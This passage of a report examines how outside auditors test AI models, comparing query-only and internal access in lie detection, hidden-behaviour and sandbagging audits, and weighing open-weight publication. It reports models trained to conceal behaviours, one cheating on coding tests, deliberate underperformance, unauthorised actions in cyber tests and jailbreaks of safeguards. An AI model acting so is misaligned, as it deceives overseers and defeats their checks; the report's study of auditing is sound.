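Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more comes from models with public weights.

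### What evaluators get

Most outside evaluators get less than AL1, mainly because they get less time. Apollo and the UK AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, half of what is appropriate for most evaluations under the Code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Apollo may have had only about three days with GPT-6 Astra, though the source is a blog by the software vendor MindStudio.

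By default, OpenAI gives outside testers the model it plans to release, and it provides helpful-only versions and non-public information when it considers them necessary for the evaluation (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model and a version without guardrails. It also received raw chains of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness and answers to a questionnaire. METR's list of what it received does not include output probabilities, fine-tuning access or activations.

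METR relied mostly on outside-the-box information for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic, which built the model, gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let it interview an employee who tracks the model's research abilities. METR also ran a few supplementary tests of its own through an API with visible reasoning. It concluded, largely from Anthropic's evidence, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate AI research projects lasting several weeks. Anthropic's staff ran white-box analyses of the model for the same system card.

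Government testers have had deeper access, at least to safeguards. OpenAI gave the UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal policy on biological misuse and the chains of thought of the models that monitor for such misuse. It also switched off some protections so that the institute could test others separately. But the institute's access still fell short in spring 2026, when it tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5. It took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration.

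Developers can also withdraw access. In 2025, Anthropic gave government researchers early versions of its models and details of its safeguards, and the UK AISI later tested Claude Mythos 5. However, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September 2026, according to a Financial Times story summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Weeks before the release, the institute had reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during cyber tests, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations. Ticong does not establish whether these events are connected. The institute may still get to test Mythos 5.1, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch.

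## How much more auditors find with deeper access

When an evaluator asks a developer for activations or fine-tuning access, neither side has good figures on how much more that access would help the evaluator find. Researchers can estimate this only with models whose faults they already know. They plant faults or collect labelled examples of bad behaviour, give auditors different levels of access, and count what the auditors detect. The models in these experiments are small or have public weights.

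### Access, data and compute

Besides access, an auditor needs data (queries and their answers) and enough computing power to analyse it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together on three audit tasks.

A small neural network, called a probe, played the auditor. It received whatever an auditor with a given level of access would see, and produced a verdict. Goyal and colleagues trained it on examples with known answers and then scored it on fresh ones. They varied the resources as follows:

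- Access started with the model's final answer. Next came the numerical scores or probabilities behind that answer, and then the hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. The probe got the layer nearest the output first.
- Data was the number of queries, from a handful to a few thousand.
- Compute was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

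Researchers trained the probe 64 times for each combination of data and access, with different random choices each time, and drew curves through the combinations that performed equally well. If a curve passes through both a combination with much data and little access and one with little data and much access, an auditor can use more of one to make up for less of the other.

For two of the tasks the score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In lie detection, it is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest reply:

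AUROC = P(score of a lie > score of an honest reply)

Suppose a detector gives two lies scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest replies scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a lie with an honest reply, and the lie scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise false alarms, because the auditor has to choose a cut-off. If lies are rare, even a good detector may flag more honest replies than lies.

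### Measuring a fairness gap

The first task was to estimate how differently a yes-or-no classifier f treats two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0]|

If a hiring model accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, for example, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data, adjusting the training to produce gaps of many sizes. The probe estimated the gap from 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses to them.

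More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, and helped mainly when the auditor had many queries but a small probe.

This is what basic statistics would suggest. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The main obstacle is sampling error, which access to hidden layers does little to reduce. If an auditor simply compares acceptance rates on n queries, split evenly between the groups, and both rates are near one half, the standard error is about 1/√n, or 0.5 with 4 queries and 0.1 with 100.

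A developer that wants to keep its model's internals private can therefore reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead. But this gap only measures the difference in how often each group gets a "yes". As the journalists in Rotterdam discovered, an auditor needs the true outcomes to find out whether a model makes more mistakes about one group. Neither queries nor access to internals will provide those outcomes.

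### Catching substituted answers

In the second task, the auditor sends an input x, but the developer cheats by running the model on a different input and reporting the result as the answer to x. A company might do this to make a biased model look fair. Goyal and colleagues made the cheating hard to spot by choosing a similar input that got the opposite classification with about the same confidence. They tested this on 1,500 small classifiers.

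With predictions alone, the probe scored 0.50 however much data or compute it had. Either input could produce a bare "yes", so the probe could detect a swap only if it could already predict the model's answer. On average, the raw output score added 0.08 and the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose. The average with full access was therefore about 0.69, which is far from reliable, but it includes runs with a single query per model, where even full access did little better than chance. Results stopped improving much after about 100 queries per model, and a bigger probe rarely helped.

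How much access the auditor needs also depends on how careful the cheater is. In a trial version, Goyal and colleagues didn't match the model's confidence on the two inputs. The substituted inputs then tended to be borderline cases, and the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly all of them.

The simulated developer handed over the real hidden-layer values for the substituted input, but a determined developer could invent those too. Goyal and colleagues expect consistent values across several layers to be harder to fake than a yes-or-no answer, but they didn't test this. Cryptographic proofs would address the problem more directly.

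### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Their replies came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest answers. A user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is the name of a city", and the system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

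These are the average AUROC scores of the largest probe across the four models:

| What the probe received | 100 transcripts | 560 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

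An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (0.92) did slightly better than one with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts (0.90). The best results needed both hidden layers and many transcripts. The auditor with no hidden layers still had word probabilities, which many evaluators don't get.

Almost all the benefit of using the model's internals came from the first layer the probe received. Goyal and colleagues averaged that layer's activations over each reply and compressed them to 256 numbers, which a developer could in principle supply without opening the rest of the model. More compute helped little. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the neural probes.

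The results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show. On Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without the layer scored 0.88. On Gemma both scored 0.93, and on Mistral the larger set of transcripts scored higher, at 0.88 to 0.85. A rule that sets the right level of access for one model could therefore require too much or too little for another. More varied data might also have narrowed the gap, since the 3,000 transcripts covered only about 300 different statements.

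Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In one, the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user states a harmful purpose. In another, it picks a wrong option on such a question, and in a third it misdescribes its own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Scores ranged from 0.47 for Mistral picking wrong options, which is no better than chance, to 0.87 for Qwen denying knowledge.

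More access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. When Llama and Mistral picked wrong options, the probes scored 0.57 and 0.56 with access to text and word probabilities, but 0.49 and 0.47 with access to every layer. Probes with access to hidden layers also scored 0.015 to 0.028 lower on new lies, on average, when trained on 3,000 transcripts instead of 100. This may be because the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.98 to how such a detector would perform in a real audit.

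### When one resource can replace another

More data can replace deeper access only if the outputs contain the information the auditor wants. Outputs contain what an auditor needs to measure the fairness gap, but bare predictions don't reveal substituted answers. In lie detection, the wording of a reply reveals some lies, but the model's activations reveal more.

For some statistical audits, the benefit of deeper access can be calculated mathematically. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) analyses audits in which the model's owner does most of the calculation and the auditor checks it. If g is the size of the difference the audit has to resolve, an auditor with black-box access to a real population needs on the order of 1/g² fresh records. An auditor who can choose the random numbers from which a generator produces the test records needs only about 1/g calls. Ignoring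 constant factors, for g = 0.01 that is 100 calls instead of 10,000 records. The extra access is to the source of the test records, and the model's internals stay closed.

The results from Goyal and colleagues are less exact, and several features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to closed language models. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five inputs and had three narrow hidden layers. Most of the lies were ones the models had been told to tell. "Compute" meant the size of the probe, so the finding that compute matters little doesn't apply to the budget for running the audited model. That budget had a large effect in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

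The probes were also trained on examples already labelled as honest or dishonest. An auditor of a new closed model would have to create those labels, which may be harder than getting the access. Each score is only a lower bound on what an auditor with those resources could achieve, because a better method might extract more from the same access.

### A language model as the auditor

A probe can only do the task it was trained for, but an auditor who can decide what to try next might learn more from plain queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the auditor.

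They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s, to train eight models that predict death or dependency after a stroke. The models were of four kinds, from logistic regression to neural networks. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each by adding an error δ to the model's output f:

f′(x) = f(x) + δ(x)

The output is in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In one copy, δ lowered the log-odds for one subgroup by 1, which turns a 50% risk into 27%. In another, it reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that, for example, being unconscious on arrival lowered a patient's predicted risk. In the third, it added an abrupt jump at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

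Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which were flawed. It could write code and get a model's predictions for any patients it invented, but it couldn't see inside the model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96% (95% confidence interval 80% to 99%). The interval is wide because the three runs on each model always gave the same result, so in effect Astra found 23 of 24 flaws. The one it missed was the smallest of the reversals.

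Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something real but too small to pass the check, typically a small step in a model built from decision trees, which predict in steps anyway. In 15% of the checkable reports, the program found no sign of the problem in the model. Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. It still listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs that found it.

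A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the task found all 24 flaws. They wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for, and gave it a list of established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. Astra's prompt also named the three kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show how well Astra would detect a kind that nobody had mentioned.

The white-box condition was very limited. Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of two neural networks and asked it to write a simpler formula that reproduced their predictions. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' outputs, compared with 94.7% when Astra could only query the networks. Both networks were clean, so this measures how well Astra could describe a model, not whether weights help it find flaws.

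An earlier experiment, Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026), did compare access to the weights with queries alone for finding a flaw. They trained a tiny network on simulated patients, with some deaths missing from the records of women farmers over 65, so that it underestimated the risk for that group. Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three with queries alone. Its ability to run calculations made more difference. With the weights written out in its prompt but no calculation tool, it found the group in at most two of three runs.

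Six runs on one network is a small sample, and these models are easy to explore from outside. The simulated network had 11 inputs and the stroke models had 25, most of them yes-or-no facts about a patient. An auditor can change one input at a time and see how the prediction changes, which isn't possible with a language model.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on language models. They trained 56 copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations, and then trained them not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the behaviour after each investigation.

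With ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings of raw text, which the audited model continued without the usual chat format. The next two best tools also used only the model's inputs and outputs.

White-box tools helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited models. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered the rate by almost four percentage points. Those models were hard to audit anyway, and in the hardest group no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

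The internals often contained useful evidence that the auditor, Haiku 4.5, failed to use. One audited model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the specific tests it was given. A tool that sorts activations into recognisable concepts detected the format of competitive programming problems, but Haiku went on asking general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, misleading tool results led it away from questions that would have worked. A stronger auditor might do better with the same tools, and the 2026 frontier models are much more capable than Haiku 4.5. The auditor also couldn't fine-tune the models in this experiment.

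*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with models trained to conceal a fact. Black-box methods worked best in every setting, and white-box methods helped, but less. In both experiments, however, the black-box methods included writing the start of the model's reply and having it continue, or having it write the user's side of the conversation. Developers don't always offer these options to customers, so an auditor with an ordinary account may do worse than the black-box results suggest.

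Auditors with deeper access did better in other experiments. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 auditing game, run by Marks and colleagues, in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to an API did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell which made the difference. Deeper access also doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably tell deliberately underperforming models from benign ones, even when they could examine the internals.

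### Questions that need internals

An auditor doesn't need access to a system's internals to measure what it does on a known range of cases, such as how often it accepts female applicants or refuses requests on a given list. More queries, realistic cases and records of what happened to people are more useful than internals for this. Internals are probably also unnecessary for finding a large flaw in a model that takes only a few dozen inputs, if the auditor can run code against it. A hospital could commission such an audit even if the vendor refused to hand over the model file.

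Access to a model's internals matters when the same output could have two different explanations. A bare "yes" may be the real answer or a substituted one, a false statement may be a mistake or a lie, and a failed test may show a missing ability or a hidden one. In these cases, an auditor has good reason to ask for access to activations, and also for fine-tuning access if the question is about ability. There is good evidence that activations help detect known kinds of lies, but only weak evidence that they help with unfamiliar kinds. An auditor therefore shouldn't give much weight to a clean result from a lie detector without first testing the detector on several kinds of lies.

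Correcting a flaw, unlike finding one, requires changing the model. When Liu and Yang asked Astra to edit the weights of the network that underestimated risk for older women farmers, Astra's best attempts removed most of the error but also shifted the predictions for other patients. A short script did slightly better. An auditor who can find a flaw through queries may therefore do best to report it, leave the repair to the developer, and then rerun the same queries on the corrected version.

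Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. A law that guaranteed white-box access but allowed only 100 queries would not meet a fairness auditor's needs. If a law guaranteed unlimited queries but only yes-or-no answers, an auditor could not detect a developer that swapped the answers.

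## What published weights add to safety research, and what they cost

Most of the experiments that compared levels of access used models with public weights. Researchers could plant hidden behaviours in 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, for example, because Meta lets anyone download and retrain it. Supporters of publication draw on cases like this to argue that published weights make AI safer. Their argument has five premises:

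1. Many independent researchers find faults that the developer and a few chosen testers would miss.
2. A published model stays the same, so other teams can repeat an experiment.
3. Anyone can study the model's internals without permission.
4. What researchers learn from open-weight models also holds for closed ones.
5. These gains exceed the risk that publication adds.

### Many examiners

Z.ai, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model GLM-5.3 on 28 August 2026, and at least five outside organisations had reported on it by the end of October. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the model's hacking ability on 17 September. Anthropic published an analysis on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated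 attempts.

The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, behaviour that the headline of Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes as cheating. In an evaluation published on 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute rated the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The research group Epoch AI used the model to look for flaws in real software.

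Z.ai could not have stopped any of this work once the weights were public, whereas Anthropic was able to decline a pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). But much of the work on GLM-5.3 covered hacking, where Z.ai had already reported a large improvement. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai's model card gave scores of 24.4 for the previous model and 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on one test of exploiting software flaws. The ignored instructions are a better example of what extra examiners can add, because they also matter to ordinary customers.

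The examiners were also mostly well-funded organisations. KIberblick, a German AI news site, says running GLM-5.3 takes at least 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary desktop computer. CSET says many researchers lack the computing power to study open models rigorously.

Large numbers of testers don't necessarily find much. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) describes an early OpenAI contest that offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of safety problems in ChatGPT. The contest drew more than 1,500 submissions but seemed to yield few discoveries that OpenAI's own testers hadn't already made. Entrants could only query the model, so the contest is weak evidence about what a large group with access to the weights would find.

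### Fixed copies and replication

A closed model can change between one experiment and the next. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers. Scores shifted by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. The two GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so outsiders can't repeat the tests on them.

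Michaelov and colleagues argue that some research doesn't depend on a closed model staying available or unchanged. Anyone can check a proof the model produced, even after the model is gone. But a researcher measuring how a model usually behaves needs to know that it will stay the same and which part of the system produced the answers. A commercial service may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a second model. A researcher who runs downloaded weights knows exactly which model is answering and can keep a copy.

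Two government bodies tested Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, after its release in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found the same on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. But on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The agreement on the short tasks makes both results more credible. Other teams can keep testing GLM-5.2 as long as someone has a copy, but they can repeat the comparison with Opus only while Anthropic offers those models.

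Even with the same weights, two teams may get different results if their hardware, software or numerical precision differs. Michaelov and colleagues therefore want researchers to report these details and publish their code.

### Studying internals without permission

Researchers who want to examine a model's activations or retrain it usually need published weights, because developers of closed models seldom give outsiders that kind of access. Even AISI, a government body, relies on open weights for some of its Model Transparency team's work.

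This research has produced useful warnings as well as new tools. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained on open-weight models, for example, did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. An auditor of a closed model who didn't know this might be too trusting when such a detector found no lies.

Outsiders with the weights can also test whether a safeguard survives deliberate tampering. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which developers removed hazardous material from the training data. The resulting models resisted malicious retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The protection is incomplete because a user can still supply the missing information when running the model.

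Weights alone don't let researchers trace a behaviour back to its cause in training. They may also need the training data or code, which most open-weight developers withhold. Tse and colleagues accept that outsiders can't reproduce a model's training from its weights. A fully open model such as OLMo can therefore be more useful for this work than a stronger model whose training data is withheld.

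### Do the findings hold for closed models?

Most people who use the strongest AI use closed models, so the safety case for publishing weights depends heavily on whether findings from open-weight models also hold for closed ones. Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Unpredictable Safety*, first giving five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters harmful requests from seven ethical domains, in 4,200 interactions. The models' willingness to help depended strongly on the subject. Mistral Nemo supplied surveillance designs every time but helped with only 26.7% of trafficking requests.

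Bugaud then collected 4,163 responses from five closed models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and three versions of Claude). These models complied less often than the open ones, but the pattern across domains was the same, and they were again most permissive on scientific fraud and surveillance. Someone who had studied only the open models would have predicted where the closed ones were weakest, but would have overestimated how often they complied.

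The lower rates may not come from the closed models themselves. Bugaud used the models through GitHub Copilot's command-line tool, a coding product that may add its own instructions. This is the problem Michaelov and colleagues describe, and Bugaud couldn't solve it without direct access to the models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released much stronger models since.

Other studies compare the average safety of the two groups:

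- *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific requests, found that closed models refused 58.2% on average and open ones 44.0%. When they did answer, their average harm scores were close, at 2.491 and 2.626. The closed models differed much more among themselves, from 1.783 for GPT-5.4 to 3.424 for Grok-4.1-Fast.
- *DeepSight* (2026) found the two groups very similar on text. Once tasks involved other media as well, closed models were safer in all six categories it measured.
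- *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a median violation rate of 72.8% for 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for 26 proprietary ones. Age also seems to matter, since the old proprietary model GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 93.3%.

These averages show that a failure rate measured on open models is a poor estimate of the rate for a closed one. They can't show whether findings transfer in general, because two groups with the same average might fail on different requests.

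Findings about safeguards seem to transfer least reliably from open models to closed ones. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that usually worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because a closed service can add protections that a downloaded file lacks. Earlier attacks developed on open models worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2, so auditors should still try such attacks on newer closed models.

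An outsider can't check whether something found in Llama's activations also occurs in Claude's. The general methods do carry over to closed models. Anthropic's staff, for instance, examined activations to find signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognized when it was being tested. But the lie detectors' performance varied greatly even between two open-weight families, Qwen and Mistral, so an auditor would need to recalibrate such a tool for each closed model.

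### What a developer can't take back

A developer can publish a closed model later, but can't withdraw one that people have already copied. The developer also can't monitor what they do with their copies, ban abusive users or make anyone install a corrected version. Seger and colleagues point out that safety updates often remove abilities, so people who want those abilities have a reason to keep the old version.

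People with the weights can also remove a model's filters and undo its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. One capable group can alter a model and share the result, so others can misuse it without having the skill to alter it themselves. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess the worst that a well-resourced group could do with a model, and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

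Losing monitoring also harms research. A closed developer can use its logs to see how often people try to misuse its model and whether a safeguard stops them. Nobody has such logs for private copies of GLM-5.3, so researchers have to infer misuse from incidents, altered copies that people post publicly, and abuse of similar models that companies host.

Uncertainty about a model's dangers is a reason to delay publishing its weights, because a developer who waits can still either publish or withhold them. But delay also has permanent downsides, such as the loss of months when researchers could have been studying the model.

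### The marginal-risk test

Much of the debate turns on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals would carry out 100 serious attacks a year with existing tools, and 103 if a developer published a new model. Even if they used the new model in 40 of those attacks, its marginal risk would be three attacks a year, because the other 37 would have happened anyway. Publication passes the test if its benefits outweigh the harm from the three additional attacks.

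OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with other models before releasing its weights in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, whose weights were already public, did about as well. A supporter of publishing weights can conclude that gpt-oss-120b gave attackers little they didn't already have. An opponent can reply that open models had nearly caught up with closed ones on a dangerous subject, where the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

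Supporters and opponents of publishing weights measure the added risk against different baselines. Supporters tend to count whatever closed models can do as already available. Opponents count only what an attacker could get from a closed model despite its safeguards, which makes the added risk of an open one look larger. Fasano and colleagues take the second approach when they conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. The second baseline is better for estimating harm, provided that someone has tested how well the closed model's safeguards work.

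The choice of baseline also matters over time. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the last, the total rises by 63%, even though each developer can truthfully say it added little. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. They also recommend the heaviest testing for open releases that exceed the best closed models, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. Z.ai co-wrote this framework and sells models of the kind it covers, so it has an interest in where the thresholds are set.

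Evidence about whether GLM-5.3 has caused harm is hard to interpret. Nathan Lambert, a defender of open models, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level with little visible effect. A rush of critical software flaws then came to light in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), written a few weeks after his original claim, Lambert largely stood by this view but admitted that he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

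Lambert discusses Epoch AI's experiment, in which GLM-5.3 helped build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. He notes that an attacker would still have to get victims to the page and complete other steps. The October disclosures don't establish GLM-5.3's marginal risk either, because defenders find flaws in order to fix them and can use closed models to do it. Measuring that risk would require identifying the attacks that couldn't have happened without GLM-5.3, which is very difficult without usage records.

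### Should open models stay behind?

In 2023, Seger and colleagues accepted that open-source release had brought large net benefits so far, but argued that some models likely to be developed soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Publishing ordinary software tends to favour defenders because they can fix a bug quickly and send the fix to users automatically. Flaws in an AI model are harder to locate and repair, and its developer can't push a fix to downloaded copies. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing more capable models would favour attackers.

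Seger and colleagues proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness. A developer could release a model in stages and watch how people misuse it, or let vetted researchers fine-tune it through a "research API". It could also let selected groups download the weights, pay the public for reports of safety failures, or have an independent body decide which researchers get access. They acknowledged that these groups could leak the weights and that developers might choose friendly auditors. Three years later, evaluators of the strongest closed models still rarely get the deeper access a research API was meant to provide, which weakens the claim that these alternatives can replace publication.

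AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to a lasting gap between open and closed models. Its main example is OpenAI, which released its gpt-oss models two days before the stronger GPT-5. It argues that governments should restrict open models only when there is strong evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Security firms, online platforms and sellers of synthetic DNA can also prevent harm, so model safeguards needn't be the only protection. A permanent gap would leave researchers and businesses dependent on a few companies for systems they can't inspect.

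In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. This weakens the essay's claim that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but its argument about dependence doesn't rest on that claim. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a 2024 US government report found that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions on open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor risks and act on them.

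Seger and colleagues and AI Frontiers both support testing before release. They differ mainly on what to do when the tests are inconclusive, with Seger and colleagues more willing to wait and AI Frontiers favouring publication by default. Seger has since said that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Better research access to closed models wouldn't address that concern, because their developers would still control them.

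### Publishing now, later, or a lesser model

A developer that wants to help safety researchers can publish its best model at once, publish it after a delay, or publish an older or smaller one.

| Choice | What researchers gain | What they miss | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model now | Internals of a model in current use | Training data and logs, unless the developer adds them | Highest, especially if no open model is as capable |
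| Best model after a delay | A permanent copy of a model they have already tested from outside | Problems that appear only in newer models | Lower if open rivals have caught up |
| Older or smaller model | A cheap model that many groups can alter and rerun | Behaviour that appears only in larger or newer models | Usually lowest |

Publishing weights immediately is best for studying new problems, such as test recognition in the latest models, while people still use those models. Z.ai came close to this with GLM-5.3. KIberblick reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and needed more safeguards. Selected security partners tested it first, and Z.ai released the weights two weeks later. That delay is shorter than the 20 business days Charnock and colleagues recommend for an outside evaluation.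 Anthropic easily got past the safeguards a month later, so the delay seems to have added little protection.

Waiting longer to publish a model's weights gives defenders more time to prepare. Anthropic's partners used limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before similarly capable models were public. How long the delay should last depends on how far the best open-weight model trails the closed one. AISI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap held, publishing a closed model after a year would add little hacking risk, because comparable open models would already have been available for at least five months. AISI's estimate doesn't cover other dangers, such as biological misuse, so a developer would have to check those separately.

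Researchers would benefit from the published weights of a year-old closed model even if open models were just as capable. They could repeat experiments they had run through its API and look for the internal causes of the results. They could also check whether findings from Llama or Qwen also hold for it, which would test the weakest premise in the case for publication. Governments could encourage such releases by paying for them.

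More people can take part in research on smaller models, and Bugaud's results suggest that these models can show where larger closed models are likely to fail. But Seger and colleagues warn that some abilities appear only in more advanced models. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards unlocks more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones, so tests on a small model can understate the risk of tampering.

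A smaller model trained by the same methods as a company's closed model might be a better stand-in for it than another company's model. The company could check this by running outside researchers' tests on both its own models and publishing the results side by side.

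## Why companies keep models closed, and when opening pays

Publishing a model's weights helps safety researchers, but this is seldom a company's main reason for doing it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), which announced the release of the model's weights on 15 October, gives safety research half a sentence. Most of the rest is about coding, running the model on desktop computers and where to download it. Even without laws or subsidies, developers have commercial reasons both to close a model and to open it. They state some of these reasons, and outsiders have to infer the rest from what the companies sell and release.

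### What closing earns and protects

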